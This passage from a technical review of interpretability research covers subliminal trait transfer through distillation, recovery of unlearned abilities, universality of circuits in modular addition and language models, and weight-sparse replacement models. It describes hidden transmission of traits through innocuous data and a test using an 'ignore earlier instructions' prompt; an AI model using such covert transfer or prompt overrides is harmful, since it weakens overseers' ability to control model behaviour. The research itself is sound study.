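The overlap can't be negative, so the student's weights move at least partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, even though the student trains only on numbers. The calculation doesn't guarantee that they move far enough for the trait to appear, and it fails for a student that started from different weights, because that student's outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait.

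*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that a shared start is required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't. They fine-tuned many small Pythia models on number lists and counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models had the same starting weights but had seen their training text in a different order, 47% passed, with a median gain of 6 points. When the starting weights differed too, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

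Sharing the teacher's starting weights therefore made a large difference in Pythia, though it was not necessary. It mattered less in OLMo, another family of open models. Students there that shared only the teacher's starting weights gained a median of 2.1 points, while those that shared only its training text gained 3.4.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for text that the students wrote themselves. Here, students from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. This may be partly because the signal is less hidden. The text doesn't mention the animal, but the teacher gives its name a higher probability than usual. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each position, excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced the effect.

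Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did get it when training all the weights of a small Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect often depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student named wolves in 50% of replies with the original instructions and 13% without them.

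The teacher probably passes on something much simpler than a circuit. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work showed that a steering vector can approximate the effect of the teacher's instructions, and that the student learns a similar vector. The student may not even acquire a preference, since most of these experiments can't distinguish a model that has come to love owls from one that is just more likely to mention them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested for transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two larger models with different designs, and found none in either direction.

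### Abilities that stay behind

A student can also keep less than its teacher has. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new, randomly initialized model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages.

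Both students produced outputs almost identical to the oracle's. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the new model learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. An arithmetic experiment, in which multiplication and division were the abilities to remove, gave the same result. The students therefore differed internally, despite having the same teacher and nearly the same behaviour, because they started from different weights.

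An oracle is rarely available, so the experiments also used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. These teachers performed badly in Korean but relearned it quickly. New students trained on their outputs relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The students had seen Korean text during distillation, but only with their teachers' poor predictions for it. Relearning speed measures behaviour, so these experiments show that something remained in the teachers' weights but don't identify the circuit or features involved.

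This limits what a successful unlearning test can show. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave like a teacher instructed to withhold certain knowledge. When a prompt told both models to ignore earlier instructions, the trained model kept withholding facts about Harry Potter, but the teacher did not. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, the hidden ability returned through further training, which is a harder test than a prompt.

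Training a new student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried something in between. They damaged the unlearned model's weights θ by mixing in random noise *N*, then repaired the model by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

At α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model, and at α = 1 it keeps none of the old weights. β sets the strength of the noise. Higher values of α slowed relearning, but the repair took more compute. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic abilities needed about 0.55. On a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, the method made dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to recover but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off on that model.

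The same procedure could test whether DistilGPT2 inherited its heads from GPT-2. Researchers could initialize several students from GPT-2's layers with different amounts of noise, distil each one until its outputs match the teacher's equally well, and check whether the student's L4H1 still performs the function of the teacher's L9H1. If other heads take over that function as the noise increases, the match in DistilGPT2 came from the copied weights.

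## Whether algorithms recur in separately trained networks and other architectures

DistilGPT2's heads probably resemble GPT-2's because engineers copied some of GPT-2's weights into it. Networks that start from unrelated random weights have no such link, so anything their mechanisms share must come from the task, training data, architecture or training method. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the deliberately speculative claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which became known as the universality hypothesis. Their evidence came from image models, many of which have early-layer curve detectors built from similar connections.

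If the universality hypothesis is true, researchers can learn about large models by studying small ones; otherwise, they have to interpret each model separately. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models follow common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The weak version is a kind of multiple realization, in which each network implements the same family of algorithms differently.

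### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have tested both versions mostly on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a limit *p*, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks learn the task perfectly, and with *p* = 59 researchers can check all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one small transformer does it. The network places each number on a circle, with *a* at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The whole number *k* is called the frequency, and *k* = 1 gives an ordinary clock face. The network then finds the point whose angle is the sum of the two input angles, using identities such as

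cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The right answer scores 1, the highest possible score. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, however, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.994, so a small error could change the result. Networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the scores. At *k* = 17, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores only −0.24. An answer that is wrong by 7 scores 0.994 at that frequency but 0.73 at *k* = 1, while only the right answer scores 1 at both.

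Chughtai and colleagues extended this algorithm to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the two input matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different set.

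Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of small network on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and found the same family of algorithms in all of them. But when they trained 50 networks on the reorderings of five objects, networks with different seeds learned different sets of matrices, and even different numbers of sets. The claim "this network adds by combining rotations" therefore holds across seeds, but "this network uses frequency 17" may not. Chughtai and colleagues took their results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

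Some of the agreement between networks comes from the mathematics. Any table with one row per operation can be written as a mixture of these sets of matrices, so researchers could describe any network this way, whatever it was doing. But nothing guarantees that a few sets will be enough. The evidence for a shared algorithm comes from two results in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely. Two sets of matrices, covering 17 of the 120 possible dimensions, accounted for almost all of the input embeddings (the vectors the network looks up for its inputs). And when they removed the larger set's version of the combined operation from the neurons, the network did worse than guessing.

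### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer with its attention fixed to a constant pattern seemed to add by a different method from the clock algorithm. In the clock algorithm, attention helps multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, which constant attention cannot do. This network could still add the coordinates and work with the midpoint of the two inputs.

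On a 12-hour clock, where each hour covers 30 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network can double an angle without multiplying because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within 0.17 of cos 2*t*, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because it sorts midpoints into slices of the disc.

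The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 12. The pizza's scores reflect this problem with an extra factor:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, the factor is 0.999 when *a* and *b* are 1 apart. When they are 29 apart, it is about 0.03, and the right answer's lead over its neighbours falls from 0.006 to 0.00015. At *k* = 2, numbers 29 apart are nearly side by side and the factor is again 0.999, so a network with several frequencies can still answer correctly.

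The two algorithms therefore behave alike in an intact network but not in one reduced to a single frequency. Zhong and colleagues reduced each network by keeping only one circle of its embeddings. The constant-attention network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain distances between *a* and *b*. The accuracy of an ordinary transformer, which they took to be using the clock algorithm, did not depend on that distance. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the reduced constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

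They then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the algorithm the networks learned changed from pizza to clock. In wider networks, this change happened closer to ordinary attention. All the networks in this comparison answered every test question correctly.

However, the comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form circles. Zhong and colleagues found that 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained met their standard for a circle, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The standard was strict, so some of the other networks may have had slightly distorted circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those networks' algorithms for later study.

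### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They looked at what each MLP neuron receives before its nonlinear function. In most neurons, it is close to the sum of two waves with the same frequency:

cos(2π*ka*/*p* + φ) + cos(2π*kb*/*p* + φ′)

The phases φ and φ′ set where each wave peaks. If φ = φ′ in every neuron of a given frequency, those neurons carry only two numbers, the sum of the inputs' cosines and the sum of their sines. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm, and over all inputs they form a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons carry the coordinates of *a* and *b* separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of *a* to those of *b* maps the torus onto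 the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the disc there too. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons they examined. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded the pair of inputs that activated each neuron most. In networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, these pairs lay mostly near *a* = *b*, as expected if the phases are equal. These two kinds of network were at least five times closer to each other on this measure than to networks that receive *a* and *b* side by side, which form a torus.

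This corrects the earlier account, since the supposed clock network does not have a pure clock representation in its first layer. But the two kinds of network still differ in how similarly a score responds to changes in the two inputs' embeddings. Zhong and colleagues had measured this and found the responses very similar in a pizza and less similar in a clock. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the measurement on their networks, constant and ordinary attention were 0.77 apart, while the most different pair of designs was 1.38 apart. They label this difference extremely strong in their table but describe the two as very close in their text. On the other measure, how much the scores depend on the distance between *a* and *b*, the two were only 0.21 apart.

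To include the torus networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use a wider description, in which all the designs map a torus to a circle. This description is much weaker, because it follows almost entirely from circular embeddings and correct answers. Two inputs that are each on a circle already form a torus, and a network that adds correctly has to separate the answers, which also lie naturally on a circle. The description also doesn't predict which sums a network would get wrong if it lost all but one frequency, because some networks that fit it have the extra factor and others don't.

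Another wide description does predict how many frequencies a network needs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats clocks and pizzas as versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, while acknowledging their low-level differences. In the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. For example, only 8 has the remainders 2 and 3. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a few groups of candidates, and several frequencies together leave just one candidate. If so, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of *p*, which cannot be predicted from the distinction between clocks and pizzas.

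The December 2025 results therefore support weak universality in two ways. Finding the disc in a supposed clock strengthens the hypothesis because it extends a fairly specific description to more networks. Grouping discs and tori together gives weaker support, because it makes the hypothesis less specific and so easier to satisfy. Neither result supports strong universality, since networks still learn different frequencies.

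Comparisons of larger networks have the same problem. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review evidence that networks with different seeds, sizes and architectures form similar representations. They compare this to universality in physics, which Batterman explains by showing that microscopic details make no difference to the large-scale behavior. But they note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

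### Language models with different seeds and sizes

In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues argued that circuit analyses of language models are consistent across training and scale. Later work often cites their paper and others as evidence that circuits such as induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, recur in models of many sizes.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 MLP blocks in each layer. Xu reports that every model needs a small group of these heads, usually three to six. In a 124-million-parameter model, ablating six heads lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens from 16% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% when random heads in the same layers were ablated. Three of the six turned out to be previous-token heads, and ablating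 any one of them had little effect.

The evidence is weaker for the larger models because they did so badly on this test. OLMo 1B got only 1% of 2,000 sequences right, or about 20. That is far better than chance, with nearly 10,000 possible tokens, but a few heads could be necessary for those 20 answers without accounting for most of how the model handles repetition. The mixture-of-experts design is also a weak test of universality, since it changes the MLP blocks but not attention.

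Xu also trained a small model six times, each time from a different seed. All six models had 128 heads and learned to repeat a codeword from earlier in the text. The search found a different set of heads for each seed. In the first model, it found four heads in the first layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, but ablating four others in the same layer had no effect. In a second model, it found two heads in each of the last two layers.

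In the second model, however, ablating the heads with the same numbers as the first model's four reduced accuracy from 53% to 25%, slightly more than ablating the second model's own four. Xu concludes that both models use these first-layer heads. But head numbers don't correspond across seeds, so such a match would be a coincidence. Perhaps the second model needs most of its first-layer heads, so losing any four of them would reduce accuracy by a similar amount. Xu's control for this model removed random heads only from the last two layers, so it cannot rule that out.

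Continued training seems to disturb a circuit much less than a new seed does. The 124-million-parameter model was trained on one collection of web text and then on another, and the same five heads met Xu's standard for induction before and after the second stage. We would expect this if components keep the functions they acquire in training, though both collections were English web text and the second stage was short.

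Algorithms for more complicated tasks may vary more between models. Xu reports in a companion paper that different model families solve tasks such as the names task with different main attention patterns. Induction might recur because it is simple and useful in nearly all text, while a task that combines several steps can be solved in more ways.

### When attention heads share their values

An architecture can also change how many parts a circuit seems to have. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys, which determine which positions it attends to, and its own values, which determine what it copies. Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

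*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia models, which use standard multi-head attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many ablations it took to do 80% of the possible damage on each task. The factual questions were limited to those that every model in the same family could answer.

| Model | Attention | Names task | Repeated tokens | Factual questions |
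|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that a model's architecture is a better predictor than its size of how concentrated a circuit is, and that grouped attention may make large models easier to study. In Qwen2.5, the same heads mattered most for both easy and hard facts, while in Pythia the most important heads differed between the two.

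The counts are not comparable, however. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to heads sharing keys and values, since disabling one set disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set, so one ablation disrupts as many heads as six ablations in Pythia. This sixfold difference can't explain a ratio of 50 to 1, but it could account for much of the gap on repeated tokens.

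In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for both the names task and the factual questions was in the first layer, and all later layers depend on the first. Removing it may damage the model's processing of any text, in which case the head is not a circuit for recalling facts. Venkatesh's control for the names task ablated a random head in a middle layer, so it doesn't rule this out. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text after ablating the first-layer head would show whether the damage is specific to these tasks.

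The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and the factual questions had different formats. Training two otherwise identical models with the two kinds of attention would isolate the effect of attention type. Even then, counting heads would not show whether the models go through the same steps. He and colleagues found that two heads were sufficient to carry the answer when the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model recalled capitals. This is compatible with one head being necessary, because one experiment tested sufficiency and the other tested necessity.

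### From writing in order to filling in blanks

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time and use only the text so far. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, and each position can use the text on both sides. Training a diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so developers often convert an autoregressive model into one by training it further.

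Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two 7-billion-parameter autoregressive models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, with the masked diffusion models converted from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA. Because conversion starts from the original weights, the parts keep their positions, so the researchers could compare connections directly. For each task, they estimated the influence of every connection and kept the top 1,000 in each model. They then measured how much the original and converted models' sets overlapped, and the average layer of the influential parts.

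| Task | Overlap, Qwen to Dream | Average layer | Overlap, Llama to DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.19 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.09 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Years | 0.29 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.05 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.01 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.03 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Filling a gap | 0.23 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.02 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

The names and years tasks depend only on earlier text. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, so its first step depends on later ones. Filling a gap also depends on the text after it. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps the old mechanism where it still suits the task and reorganizes it where the task requires using the whole sequence.

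The shift in layers supports this better than the overlaps do. In both models, the influential parts moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier on the last two tasks, but at most 6 on the first two. The overlaps don't divide the tasks the same way, since Dream kept more of its connections for filling a gap than for the names task. Low overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even two searches of one unchanged model can find quite different circuits. Kong and colleagues have better evidence for the names task, where ablating the connections that Qwen and Dream shared lowered accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of unshared connections left it at about 92%.

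The converted models had also improved at Countdown. Dream solved 48% of the problems, twice as many as Qwen. Kong and colleagues studied only problems that both models solved, so the change is not explained just by Dream solving problems that Qwen could not. But they measured only where the computation happens, so the same algorithm might have moved to earlier layers.

All the language models in these comparisons use attention. Mamba is a recurrent architecture, which reads a text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. A claim about name mover heads can't be true of a pure Mamba model, because it has no attention heads. The model might still solve the names task in the same three steps, by recording each name as it arrives, marking any that occurs twice, and outputting the other at the end. To test this, researchers could map the names and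 the marks onto Mamba's memory and swap them between runs, as in the experiments on the two adders. If a simple mapping worked on the trained Mamba but failed on an untrained one, that would be stronger evidence that an algorithm recurs across architectures than a comparison between two transformers, which share most of their parts by design.

### Readable models as stand-ins

Some researchers now rely on universality in practice. They build a network that is easy to interpret and hope that ordinary networks work similarly. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

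They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models (ordinary models, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well.

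The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

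Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list, which needs two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to leave out the second bracket. This happened, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

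The sparse circuit implies that models using it will fail on long lists, and dense models that nobody had used to find the circuit do fail on them. This is some evidence that the dense models also average over the text, but not strong evidence that they share the circuit. Attention always takes a weighted average, so several different bracket-counting algorithms might fail in this way.

Sparse models can't simply replace dense ones, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to a particular dense one, using what they call bridges. Before every attention and MLP block, one small map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. The maps are trained to predict each model's activations from the other's. Training also runs some layers of one model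 with the remaining layers of the other, and optimizes the combination to match the dense model's output.

Having many bridges leaves less room for the two models to differ, because they have to agree again after every block. But agreement on outputs still doesn't show that they use the same algorithm. Suppose the dense model is the left-first adder, which passes on two numbers, *a* + *b* and *c*. The sparse model adds *b* + *c* first but also keeps *a*, *b* and *c*. A bridge can compute *a* + *b* from the sparse model's separate numbers and pass it to the dense model along with *c*. Every combined run that switches from the sparse model to the dense one then gives the right total, even though the sparse model adds in a different order.

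Two checks would reveal this. First, the opposite bridge can't recover *a* from *a* + *b*, so it would predict the sparse model's activations badly. Second, changing *b* + *c* in the sparse model would change that model's answer but not the dense model's, because the bridge doesn't use *b* + *c*. An explanation of the replacement therefore applies to the original only if changes to the replacement's intermediate steps have the predicted effects in the original when carried across the bridge. This is the same standard as causal abstraction, with the bridge as the mapping.

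Gao and colleagues ran the second check twice on a four-layer dense model. In one test, they changed a value in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, switching it from double to single. Carrying this change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The other test concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the change had the expected effect, but less strongly.

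They call these results preliminary, and two successes with hand-picked values do not show that the whole circuit carries over. A steering vector computed directly from the dense model's activations on the two kinds of string might have had the same effect without any sparse model. A more informative test would change every step of the circuit in turn, including steps that should make no difference, and compare the effects.

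The circuit must also accurately describe the sparse model itself. The LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the sparse models compute. In general, searching for the smallest circuit that performs well can produce one that works only when the rest of the model is fixed at average values. Gao and colleagues accept that this kind of ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require stricter ones. They also found that some parts of the circuits do other things on ordinary code, so a label that fits a part on one task may not fit it in general.

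Other readable replacements have a similar weakness. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's MLP blocks with a dictionary of features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this method on small logical networks whose workings were known. The transcoder could match a network's behaviour while rewriting a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. If this happened with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the transcoder might show a direct route from Dallas to Austin even though the model computes Texas as an intermediate step.

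Suppressing the original model's representation of Texas can distinguish these routes, because it should change the answer if the model goes through Texas but not if the model goes straight to Austin. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas neurons in Llama, the answer changed.
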